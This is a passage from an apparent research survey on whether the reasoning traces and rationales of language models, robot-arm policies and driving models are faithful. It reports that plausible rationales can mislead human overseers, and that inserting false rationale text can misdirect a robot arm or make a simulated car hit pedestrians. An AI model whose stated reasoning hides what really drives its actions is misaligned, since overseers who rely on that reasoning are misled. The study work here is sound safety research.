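|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped trace | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

Swapped traces don't improve accuracy on ordinary problems. Puduppully and colleagues stress that the model trained on them still answers 82% correctly, but a model with no trace answers 88%. Most of these problems are short enough to solve without written steps. On hard problems, only traces related to the problem help.

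More surprisingly, models trained on traces with 10% of the sentences scrambled were as accurate as models trained on clean traces, even on the hardest problems. To scramble a trace, Puduppully and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in its opening sentences into one block and left the remaining sentences intact. The models learned to write such a block themselves, and none of the traces they wrote passed the checker.

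A person can't follow the scrambled block, but it still contains the names and numbers from the problem, and a network may be able to use them in any order. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes *reasoning tokens*, which carry information from one step of the model's computation to the next, from *reasoning text*, which is the same tokens as a person reads them. A gain in performance shows that the tokens are useful to the model, but it is not evidence that they have the same meaning in the model's computation as the text has for a reader.

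Even the model trained only on correct traces became less reliable on harder problems. The share of its correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. About half of those traces had no errors in grammar or arithmetic, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to notice anything wrong. Usually the model had used the wrong quantity in some step. Readers who check an agent's rationales on familiar tasks may therefore learn little about how far to trust them on unfamiliar ones.

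Another test changed only the question in each problem. The model's traces normally leave out steps that the question doesn't need, which looks like planning. But in training, the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked for an earlier quantity, the model sometimes kept computing towards the last one. In problems with many irrelevant facts, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. The model still left these steps out most of the time, so it does respond to the question, but part of the apparent planning came from always being trained to compute the last quantity.

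### Traces that people find hard to read

A trace can be correct and still hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared the traces that train models best with those that people like best. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with one to eight billion parameters, on questions about events that overlap in time, such as which other employer a person had while working for a certain university.

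The models learned from four kinds of trace. The first was the long reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, on questions it had answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini turned this reasoning into the second kind, short summaries, and the third, explanations written with the answer already known. A simple program wrote the fourth, which named the temporal relation and quoted the relevant fact.

Training on R1's own traces gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, and the program's traces did worse than the other three kinds. Bhambri and colleagues then recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace. Each person read five examples with the question, the answer and the trace, and rated statements about the trace from 1 to 5. The table gives four of the nine ratings. (The researchers call them medians, though figures like 3.48 look more like averages.)

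| Trace | "I could anticipate the next steps" | "Helped me understand why the model acted or concluded the way it did" | Consistent with the facts | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning | 3.48 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.45 | 4.53 | 4.24 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Written by a program | 4.82 | 4.86 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

So the traces that helped most in training were the hardest to read. But the traces also differ in length, content and style, so this doesn't show that readability itself hurts. R1's long reasoning may contain more for a model to learn from. Style could matter too. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models can learn more from a stronger model's traces than from human-written ones, even when the stronger model's traces all end in wrong answers. It suggests this is because such traces resemble what the student model already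 tends to write, and because many of their steps are valid. Results also improved when a language model paraphrased the human traces.

The ratings measure plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, not faithfulness, although Bhambri and colleagues use the word "faithfulness" for two of the statements. For those two, people rated whether the trace has gaps and whether it fits the facts in the passage. People also rated their understanding of "why the model acted or concluded the way it did" at 4.86 out of 5, even though a program had assembled the text they read by rule.

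A companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), tested deliberately wrong traces, which named the wrong type of question and quoted the wrong fact before giving the right answer. The results were mixed. On questions about time, the smaller Qwen model scored 63.9% with wrong traces, 52.9% with correct ones and 60.3% with none. On questions people had typed into a search engine, correct traces did best, at 26.3%, compared with 20.3% for wrong ones and 3.4% for none. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, wrong traces did slightly worse than correct ones on the questions about time.

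Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve performance and producing separate explanations for users. Those explanations would be easier to read but, like explanations written after an action, they might not be faithful.

### Can readers predict what the model will do?

Asking people to make predictions tests their understanding better than asking them how well they understood. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later step. The researchers knew the answers from counterfactual measurements on the model. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority vote was right only 42% of the time.

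A supervisor may not need to trace these influences if the text helps them anticipate the outcome. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations that make a supervisor more confident but little or no more accurate could be worse than none.

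The explanations seemed to help when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question, but they misled people when they included a persuasive detail irrelevant to that question. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and from it wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Studies that use language models as readers report larger benefits. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations written after the answer helped these models about as much as reasoning written before it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also finds that a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. Explanations addressed to the user help more than the raw reasoning, which is over five times as long.

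However, these automated readers are a poor substitute for people. The one in Hong and Roth's study matched the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also reports that, on several datasets, a language model scored above 0.7 at predicting another model's answers without seeing any explanation, probably because it could work out the correct answer and predict that the other model would give it.

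All of these prediction tests use questions and answers. An agent's next action may be easier to predict, because a rationale such as "move left" already names it. To find out whether people have learned how the agent decides, a researcher would need to ask them to predict what it will do in a new scene before it has written anything.

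## Editing the rationale of a driving model and a robot arm

People may be able to predict an action from a rationale that has no effect on it. Two studies from 2026 tested for an effect by editing the rationales of DeepThinkVLA, the robot arm policy, and their results seem to conflict. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, from the University of Melbourne, a correct rationale let the arm succeed despite a misleading instruction. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, from Stanford, the arm succeeded about as often whether its rationale was true, false, nonsensical or missing. The Stanford study also covers a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, which drove better with better rationales.

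### How the two policies learned

*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2.9-billion-parameter policy that observes the scene, writes a short rationale stating where the objects are and what to do next, and then outputs ten small movements at once. After those movements, it observes the scene again and writes a new rationale.

The policy first learned by imitation from 273,465 frames of demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. A large vision-language model wrote rationales for the key frames, where the gripper opened or closed, and a smaller model wrote them for the frames in between. The large model was given all the key frames in order, so its input for each rationale included what the demonstrator did next.

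Reinforcement learning followed. The policy attempted each task several times in a simulator and earned a reward for success, plus a small one for correctly formatted text. Yin and colleagues then gave each attempt a score relative to the others in its group:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Reinforcement learning gives every word and movement in an attempt the same score, so it reinforces a false sentence in a successful attempt along with the movements. The reward includes no check on what the text means. Imitation accounts for nearly all of the policy's success on LIBERO, where reinforcement learning raised the average only from 96.8% to 97.0%. On RoboTwin 2.0, a harder benchmark, reinforcement learning raised success from 52.5% to 59.3%.

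NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 writes one sentence about what the car should do and why. A second network then generates a path from the camera images and the model's internal record of that sentence. This model also has a bypass, since the path can depend directly on the images.

*Alpamayo-R1*, which describes the original version, reports a similar order of training, with imitation to teach the model to write rationales, followed by reinforcement learning. But NVIDIA's reward also covered the quality of the rationales and their consistency with the driving, and the paper reports that this stage improved consistency by 37%. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) confirms that the newer version also had reinforcement learning after its initial training. So neither policy was trained by imitation alone, and only the driving model was rewarded for acting consistently with its rationales.

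### What the arm does without its text

Yin and colleagues tested how much the version of DeepThinkVLA trained only by imitation relies on its rationales by replacing them with placeholders or random text. The effect was largest in LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's four suites, or groups of tasks.

| Text given to the arm | Success on LIBERO-Goal | Average of four suites |
|---|---|---|
| Its own rationale | 96.8% | 96.8% |
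| Placeholders | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Random text | 60.2% | 85.1% |

Random text does a lot of harm, while placeholders do almost none. Yin and colleagues say this is because the policy uses the text when there is some and otherwise relies on what it has learned to do from the image. Chen and colleagues' dropout policy may work the same way.

The DeepThinkVLA paper also argues that imitation alone produced "fake reasoning", and that reinforcement learning turned it into a working plan. Its main evidence is a test that restricts how the arm's joints can move. The imitation-only policy lost 32.0 percentage points in this test, about as much as an older policy that writes no rationales (31.6). After reinforcement learning, DeepThinkVLA lost 24.4 points.

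However, the same experiment undercuts the claim about text. Under the joint limits, hiding the rationale lowered the imitation-only policy's success rate by 4.3 points, from 64.8% to 60.5%. After reinforcement learning, hiding it lowered the success rate by 3.8 points, from 72.6% to 68.8%. Reinforcement learning improved the arm's performance under the limits, but there is no sign that it made the arm depend more on the rationale.

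Training on rationales helped more than writing them. A version trained without rationales reached 93.8% on ordinary LIBERO tasks after reinforcement learning, while the full policy reached 96.5% with its text hidden and 97.0% with it visible. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with reasoning dropout.

### Swapping the names of objects

The Melbourne researchers wanted to know which text the arm follows when its instruction and its rationale name different objects. They used LIBERO-Goal because all ten of its tasks have the same scene and objects. The starting image therefore doesn't show whether the arm has to, for example, turn on the stove, put the bowl on the plate or open a drawer.

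Their edit is an automatic *entity swap*. A program replaces each object name in a text with another name from a fixed list, using the same replacement each time the name appears. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box", which is still fluent and wrong only about the object.

They tested four combinations, with 600 attempts at each:

| Instruction | Rationale | Success |
|---|---|---|
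| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Swapped | The policy's own, written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Swapped | Written by the policy from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

For the last row, the researchers ran the policy twice at every decision. They first gave it the correct instruction, kept the rationale it wrote, and discarded its movements. They then gave it the swapped instruction with that rationale and used the movements it produced.

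Success was 47.8 percentage points higher with the correct rationale than with the one the policy generated from the wrong instruction. All ten tasks improved, but success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, while success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose only from 0% to 10.0%. Because the instruction was wrong, the right goal appeared only in the rationale, so the arm's movements must have depended on the rationale's content.

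This is strong evidence that the text can control the action, but like Zawalski and colleagues' correction test, it does not test how the model produces the text from the scene.

#### A failed prediction

Before running the last condition, the researchers hypothesized that the rationale determines which object the arm goes for and that the instruction hardly matters once the rationale exists. They therefore predicted in writing that a correct rationale would bring the arm to within 5 to 15 points of its normal success rate. The arm fell 38.0 points short of that normal rate, and they report the prediction as falsified.

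The most obvious explanation is that the arm also uses the instruction directly when it chooses its movements. But two conflicting texts might also disrupt its behavior, whichever one it would otherwise follow.

The researchers' method of inserting text accidentally doubled the markers that open and close a rationale, which could have contributed too. They checked the effect at one moment of one task by reinserting the policy's own text, and the arm's first movement changed by up to 0.024, when its largest component was only 0.092. They did not run this check over whole attempts, so the effect on success is unknown. The doubled markers can't explain why the arm moved towards the right object, since they name no object, but they could have made the rescue look larger or smaller than it was.

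The 47.8-point improvement also reflects two changes, since the researchers removed a wrong rationale and supplied a correct one. They suggest testing the swapped instruction with an empty rationale to measure how much of the improvement comes from removing the wrong one.

#### When the arm follows a false name

Swapping the names only in the rationale lowered the success rate by 20.8 points, even though the instruction was still correct. The researchers watched five attempts at turning on the stove to see what went wrong. In the three that succeeded, the false rationale named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene. In the two that failed, it named cream cheese, and one rationale ended with "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." The cream cheese was on the table, and the arm reached for it.

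Five attempts can only suggest a pattern. But most names on the replacement list belong to objects that LIBERO-Goal doesn't contain. If the arm tends to ignore names it can't match to anything, the average drop of 20.8 points may understate how well someone could misdirect it with a false rationale that names an object it can reach.

### Where the scene gives the goal away

In an earlier run, the Melbourne researchers had swapped the names in rationales across all four suites. The cost was 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. (The 20.8 points come from a later run on LIBERO-Goal with slightly different software.)

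They explain the difference by how much the task in each suite depends on the instruction. In LIBERO-Spatial, the task is always to put a bowl on a plate, and the instruction only specifies which of two identical bowls to use. LIBERO-Long has longer tasks, but eight of its nine scenes have only one task each, so a policy that recognises the scene hardly needs the instruction.

LIBERO-Object also has only one task in each of its ten scenes. The arm has to put a named item in a basket, but a policy trained on these scenes may have learned which item to move from the scene itself. A wrong name might therefore not do serious damage.

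The explanation is reasonable, although the four suites it rests on also differ in other ways. It also limits how far the rescue generalises. Editing the arm's rationale will probably have the most influence when the image is compatible with several goals, and less when the policy has learned to expect one task in that scene.

### Correcting rationales while the agent writes them

The Stanford researchers began by asking whether an agent acts better when a program corrects its reasoning as the agent writes it. They separate two requirements. A rationale is *correctable* if a program can detect and improve bad reasoning, and *actionable* if the correction changes the agent's behaviour in the direction the correction states.

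They built a checker called TRUST, a separate model that reads the image and an unfinished rationale and estimates the probability that the finished text will be correct:

V(o, r₁…r_t) = P(finished rationale is correct | o, r₁…r_t)

Each policy wrote six rationales per scene, and the checker was trained only on scenes where some of the six contradicted each other. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose AI model, judged each rationale in those scenes. In driving, it counted a rationale as correct only if the images supported all of its claims and the proposed action was appropriate. The checker learned from about 49,000 driving rationales and 47,000 from the robot arm.

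When the estimated probability falls below a threshold, TRUST steps in. It takes the ten most likely next words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words) and raises the probability of those that make a correct ending more likely:

new probability of w ∝ p(w) × exp(β(g(w) − ḡ))

Here p(w) is the policy's own probability for the word, and g(w) is the checker's log-odds that the rationale is correct if w comes next. ḡ is the average of g over the ten words, and β sets the strength of the correction. The policy's parameters never change, so TRUST can affect behaviour only through the text.

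A rationale that is correct in this sense isn't necessarily faithful.

### Better text and better driving

TRUST agreed with the judge on 88.9% of Alpamayo 1.5's rationales, and steering raised the share of correct ones from 75.9% to 90.0%. Steering fixed 76.1% of the wrong rationales and made 5.6% of the correct ones wrong. Under a second, stricter AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of correct rationales rose from 67.8% to 79.5% on 100 scenes.

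The researchers then let the model drive in 888 simulated clips based on real recordings. They focused on 300 hard clips, where the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded car's path. The share of these clips with a collision fell from 15.33% to 10.67%, or from 46 clips to 32. The model's greatest distance from the recorded path also fell, from an average of 67.33 metres to 59.56 metres.

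Across all 888 clips, the collision rate fell much less, from 16.22% to 15.32%, a difference that could be due to chance. These percentages imply that collisions on the other 588 clips rose slightly, from 98 to 104. The "hard" clips were no more prone to collisions than the rest, because the researchers chose them by distance from the recorded path.

Choosing clips where the uncorrected model did badly is also a problem because some of those results were bad luck, so a second attempt would probably go better even without correction. A comparison method provides some evidence against this explanation. The model wrote four complete rationales for each clip and used the one TRUST rated highest. The collision rate on the same hard clips stayed at 15.33%, so a second attempt alone didn't reduce collisions. But this method also raised the share of correct rationales to 85.9%, so better rationales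 don't reliably lead to fewer collisions.

#### Does the car brake because the text says so?

The Stanford researchers searched the rationales for words such as "stop" and "yield" and checked whether the car then slowed down. On the hard clips, steering raised the number of braking statements from 2,701 to 6,066, and the "total speed change" after them went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. They take this as evidence that the model's driving matches its rationales.

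The study never defines what this total is summed over. If it covers every statement in all 300 clips, the car slowed by an average of about 0.004 metres per second after each one, which is practically nothing. If it is an average per clip, the car slowed by about 1.2 metres per second after each statement, which would be noticeable. Either way, much of the change comes from the larger number of statements. A car also tends to slow down where a braking statement is appropriate, whether or not the statement has any effect, so this measure doesn't settle whether the statements affect the driving.

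Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *VLADriveBench*. They replaced Alpamayo 1.5's rationale with a fixed sentence while the model drove along an empty simulated street. When the sentence described a pedestrian blocking the lane, the model's planned path for the next two seconds became 0.35 metres shorter. A sentence about a stopped car shortened the path by 0.39 metres, and one about a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. With the stopped-car sentence in place throughout, the vehicle was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after about six seconds.

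They also reinserted the model's own text as a control, and the model's planned path did not change. The Melbourne study includes no control like this for whole attempts. In a separate test, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck on a suburban road in all four attempts while writing about nonexistent speed bumps and animals. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced its text with the clear-road sentence, it finished the route every time.

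Text that can get a stuck car moving can also make it dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues put a real obstacle in the road and inserted the clear-road sentence. The car always stopped without the inserted text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four attempts and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car that filled the lane.

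The model can therefore follow the image instead of the text when the obstacle is prominent enough. These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real driving and the simulator's images were unfamiliar to it. A model that can't interpret the scene well may rely more on its text.

#### Agreement without control

Nguyen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ORION, another driving model that writes a rationale first. In most situations, ORION's text agreed with its driving more often than Alpamayo 1.5's did, and near a target the agreement was between 76% and 98%. But sentences about a pedestrian or a red light made ORION drive faster. One of its own rationales made it slow down, and the same words in random order slowed it by almost exactly as much. The word "depicts", repeated to the same length, slowed it nearly twice as much.

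ORION's text affects its driving, but not through the text's meaning. The text and the driving probably agree because both respond to the same images. A reader who judged rationales by how well they match the driving would trust ORION's more than Alpamayo 1.5's, although only Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its text.

Alpamayo 1.5 scored badly on agreement partly because it often slowed to a crawl well before an obstacle while its text still called for braking, which the measure counted as a mismatch. With a stopped car blocking the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, agreement was only 13%.

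The braking sentences also shortened the earlier Alpamayo R1's planned path, but by only 4 to 7 centimetres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which they say R1 lacked in the form they tested. That is plausible, since NVIDIA rewarded consistency between text and driving. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

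### Better text and the same robot arm

The Stanford researchers also used TRUST on the version of DeepThinkVLA trained with reinforcement learning. The arm's text improved most on claims that seem most relevant to its movements. Claims about whether it was holding something went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, and claims about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. The accuracy of claims about positions and object names hardly changed.

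Correcting the arm's rationale did not improve its performance. Over 1,509 attempts on LIBERO-Plus, which adds visual changes such as different lighting and distracting objects, the success rate went from 78.86% to 78.26%. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so the text evidently had some effect on the arm.

#### Words about grasping and releasing

The researchers compared the arm's written intentions to grasp or release with its gripper's movement over the next ten steps. Without steering, the gripper moved as written 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and moved less than two millimetres the other 76.1% of the time. Steering raised the rate of matching movements to 14.0%.

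These figures are hard to interpret and may be less damning than they look. The arm's rationales describe a subtask, such as picking up the cream cheese and moving it above a bowl, which may take much longer than ten steps. An arm still travelling towards the cheese doesn't need to close its gripper yet, and one already holding it can't close much further. Many of the cases with no movement may therefore be consistent with the text.

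Movement in the wrong direction seems more revealing. When the text mentioned releasing, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%. But an arm whose text mentions placing an object may first have to close its gripper to pick the object up. A fairer test would include only moments when the stated action should happen immediately.

#### True, false and missing rationales

The substitution experiment avoids this problem because it compares the arm with itself. The researchers ran the same 100 attempts with different rationales, without changing the instruction. In some conditions they reversed one kind of claim, for example by changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding".

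| Rationale given to the arm | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| True | 89% |
| Claims about holding reversed | 87% |
| Object names changed | 87% |
| Claims about position reversed | 88% |
| Next action reversed | 91% |
| Nonsense | 90% |
| None | 91% |

The arm did slightly better with every replacement than with its own text, though the differences could be due to chance. With only 100 attempts, an effect of several points could also go undetected. Still, an arm that reliably followed its text should have failed often when its text read "release" instead of "grasp".

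The edits changed the gripper command in 18.6% to 26.7% of the edited steps, but the changes had little to do with the text's content. True text changed the command about as often as no text did. None of the edits measurably changed how closely the arm approached its target.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies differ most in whether anything besides the rationale specifies the goal. In the Melbourne rescue, the instruction was wrong and the image was consistent with ten goals. The Stanford researchers never changed the instruction, so their arm could learn the goal from it regardless of the rationale. An arm that uses both the instruction and the rationale could therefore show a large rescue in Melbourne's test and little effect in Stanford's.

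The studies also changed different claims, and a model can use camera images to correct a false claim about the gripper more easily than one about which object a person wants. The Melbourne researchers tried other edits, such as reversing direction words and shuffling sentences, and found that swapping object names harmed performance the most.

These differences explain why the 47.8-point rescue and Stanford's flat results can both be right. They don't explain everything, because both studies also changed object names in the rationale while the instruction stayed correct. Melbourne's average cost over the four suites is:

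(19.3 + 6.2 + 4.7 + 3.2) / 4 ≈ 8.4 points

Stanford found a gain of one point, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. That interval excludes an average loss of 8.4 points.

The mix of tasks could account for some of this gap. If few of Stanford's 100 attempts came from LIBERO-Goal, the expected loss would be smaller, since the average loss on the other three suites is 4.7 points. But it would fall within the interval only if almost none did, and LIBERO-Goal made up about a quarter of the researchers' larger set of 1,509 attempts.

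The benchmark may also matter. Stanford's arm failed 14% of the time with its own text, and a false rationale can't spoil an attempt that would have failed anyway. If the damage is proportional to the original success rate, Melbourne's 8.4 points become about 7.4, still outside the interval.

The edits also differed. Melbourne's program replaced every object name it recognised at every decision, while Stanford's researchers changed the text only where it made a claim of the kind they were editing. Melbourne's doubled markers might also have added to the damage, and a control using the arm's own text over whole attempts would show whether they did.

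The two groups may also have tested different versions of the arm. Stanford used the version trained with reinforcement learning, while the Melbourne paper mentions only the "released checkpoint". That checkpoint's normal success rate on LIBERO-Goal is 97.3%, and Yin and colleagues report similar rates before and after reinforcement learning (96.8% and 96.4%), so we can't tell from the score which version it was. Rewarding success could have taught the arm to ignore its own mistaken text, but nobody has tested this directly.

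The results for random text are harder to reconcile. Replacing the rationales with it cut Yin and colleagues' average from 96.8% to 85.1%, while Stanford's arm did no worse with nonsense than with its own rationales. Yin and colleagues describe their replacement only as "randomly generated content", so the two kinds of nonsense may have been quite different. They also used the imitation-only version, so we again can't tell whether reinforcement learning changed how the arm treats bad text.

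A researcher could resolve most of this uncertainty by running the same object swap on both versions of DeepThinkVLA, on both benchmarks, and including the control with the arm's own text. Until then, the safest conclusion is that DeepThinkVLA's text can determine the arm's goal when the image fits more than one goal and the instruction is wrong. There is little evidence that correcting the text improves the arm's ordinary performance.

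### Choosing the action to fit the text

Correcting the text may also fail to help because the text didn't cause the failure. An arm can have the correct plan, to pick up the moka pot, and still fumble the grasp. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a different robot policy. On familiar tasks, the policy's written plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

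The researchers left the text unchanged and changed how the robot chose its actions. The policy generates ten possible sequences of movements for its current plan, and a simulator predicts how each would end. GPT-4o, an AI model that can read images, compares the predicted final images with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence whose image matches. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of familiar tasks. When the camera angle and background changed, the success rate was only 45%, but still at least 17 points higher than with the alternatives.

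Wu and colleagues describe this as enforcing faithfulness, but it directly improves consistency between the plan and the result. The policy's network computes movements the same way as before. The robot as a whole becomes easier to steer through its text, because a different plan would lead GPT-4o to accept different movements. That helps an operator who corrects a mistaken plan, but it also makes the robot more likely to carry out a mistaken plan that nobody corrects.

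The method also needs good predictions of what each movement will do. In these experiments, the predictions came from copies of the simulator the robot was acting in, so they were close to perfect. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them. If a prediction were wrong, the robot could accept a movement that doesn't actually fit its plan.

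## Rewarding a driving model for consistent rationales

In *Do What You Say*, Wu and colleagues left the robot policy unchanged and checked its movements against its plan at run time. Developers could instead train the policy to make its text and actions agree. Foutter and colleagues (July 2026) argue that this training is necessary because neither copying demonstrations nor rewarding good driving makes rationales faithful.

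They first ran versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on the same 200 samples of unusual driving events. For each sample, they judged by hand whether the rationale had changed and, if so, whether it had improved. They separately measured how far each version's path was from the recorded one. The path often got closer to the recorded one even when the rationale did not improve.

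This suggests that driving can improve without better rationales, but it doesn't prove that the model drives without using its rationales. A model that follows them could write the same sensible plan as before and get better at carrying it out.

Comparisons across models support the same conclusion. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affect the car and what would happen if those things changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. The study found no statistically significant relationship between how well a model answered and how accurately it planned paths, though with so few models it could have detected only a strong one. In a test described in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), GPT-4o reasoned correctly about the car's lane but planned a path that followed false information in its prompt.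 The paper calls for training methods that take causes into account.

### What a faithful planner would have to do

Before planning a path, Foutter and colleagues' planner writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification for what the car should do (z₂) and a manoeuvre from a fixed list (z₃). If a cyclist is riding at the right edge of a narrow street, the description might mention the cyclist, the justification might be that the car should leave room, and the manoeuvre might be "in-lane nudge left". The planner then produces the path (a), which has 24 points covering the next six seconds.

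In a mechanistically faithful planner, each part would produce the next, so the camera image o could affect the path only through the text:

p(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = p(z₁|o) p(z₂|z₁) p(z₃|z₂) p(a|z₂, z₃)

The image appears only in the factor for the description. In an ordinary think-then-act planner, the factor for the path would be p(a|o, z₁, z₂, z₃), so the path could depend on the image directly and bypass the rationale.

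The equation also has to describe how the network computes its path, not just which texts and paths tend to occur together. If a researcher fixes the justification and manoeuvre by hand and then swaps the image, the path should stay the same:

P(a | do(z₂, z₃), do(o)) = P(a | do(z₂, z₃))

Foutter and colleagues' own planner doesn't have this structure, because it can still use the image when it plots the path. They train it to meet a weaker condition that they can measure, which is that five pairs must be consistent:

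- the description and the image
- the justification and the description
- the manoeuvre and the justification
- the path and the manoeuvre
- the path and the justification

A faithful planner passes all five checks if "faithful" means that each part of its output depends only on the parts it should and follows from their content. The justification then fits the description it came from, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both. If two parts conflict, the planner either used something it didn't write down or drew a conclusion its text doesn't support.

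Both halves of that definition are necessary. ORION drove faster when researchers gave it a sentence about a pedestrian, so its driving depended on the text but didn't follow from it. The check on the image also requires accurate perception, so a planner whose rationale faithfully reports a misperception will fail.

Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a planner is faithful. Suppose a planner generates a description of a pedestrian on a crossing, a statement that the car should let her pass, the manoeuvre "yield", and a path along which the car slows down. Every pair of these outputs is consistent, but the path might have been based on the brake lights of the car in front rather than on the text. Comparing the finished text and path wouldn't reveal this, but deleting the pedestrian from the text and checking whether the path changes would.

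### Teaching a critic to spot contradictions

The planner first learned by imitation, from rationales that Gemini had written for recorded drives. Gemini saw the camera image with the car's future path drawn on it, an overhead plot of the path, and a chart of the car's speed. It had instructions to justify the driving without mentioning any of these. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that such an instruction doesn't keep the answer out of the reasoning.

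To train a critic, Pinocchio, Foutter and colleagues assembled 40,000 examples of text and paths. A quarter were Gemini's annotations, and a quarter came from the imitation-trained planner. In another quarter, a program replaced one part with the corresponding part from a different scene. In the rest, Gemini rewrote one part to introduce a subtle contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled each pair of parts in every example as consistent or inconsistent.

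Four people labelled 100 of the examples to check Gemini's judgement. Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check. These figures leave out examples where the people split two against two, which were probably the hardest. Foutter and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

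Gemini's average kappa with individual people was as high as the people's average with each other on four of the five checks. On the other check, which concerns what the justification is based on, Gemini's average was 0.385, compared with 0.526 between people.

A more basic problem is that the study also presents that check as a comparison between the justification and the written description, but Gemini's labelling instructions are to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description. The labels therefore don't really test whether the justification is consistent with the description. A planner could leave a pedestrian out of its description, cite her in its justification, and still pass.

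The critic is a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates how likely each pair is to be consistent. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent examples, was 87% on 250 held-out labels. It did best at judging whether the manoeuvre fits the justification (94%) and worst on the check with the confused instructions (78%).

Ideally, Foutter and colleagues would minimise the path error while requiring each check to pass at a set rate. They can't observe true consistency during training, so they add the critic's estimates to the reward instead:

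reward = −(average path error) + Σ log P(pair is consistent) + format score

The format score is +1 for well-formed output and −10 otherwise. Because of the logarithm, one clear contradiction lowers the reward sharply. If the critic gives all five pairs a probability of 95%, the total penalty is about 0.26 points. If one pair drops to 1%, the penalty rises to about 4.8 points. That increase lowers the reward as much as adding 4.5 metres to the planner's average path error.

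### What imitation achieved by itself

Foutter and colleagues further trained copies of the imitation-trained planner with different rewards. One reward depended only on the accuracy of the path. Another was a score from 0 to 5, given by a general-purpose model that compared the planner's output with the recorded rationale and path. All of the training used drives in the United States. The main test used about 20,000 scenes from Germany, and Gemini judged the results.

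| | Imitation only | Path accuracy rewarded | Model judge | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification is grounded | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Manoeuvre fits justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path fits manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Path fits justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Passes all five checks | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
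| Average path error | 6.117 m | 4.169 m | 4.282 m | 4.324 m |

The most important result for imitation learning is that a planner trained only to copy actions and reasons was consistent with itself and the scene in just 27.7% of its outputs. The rate was only 31.8% on American scenes, so the unfamiliar country isn't the main cause of the inconsistency.

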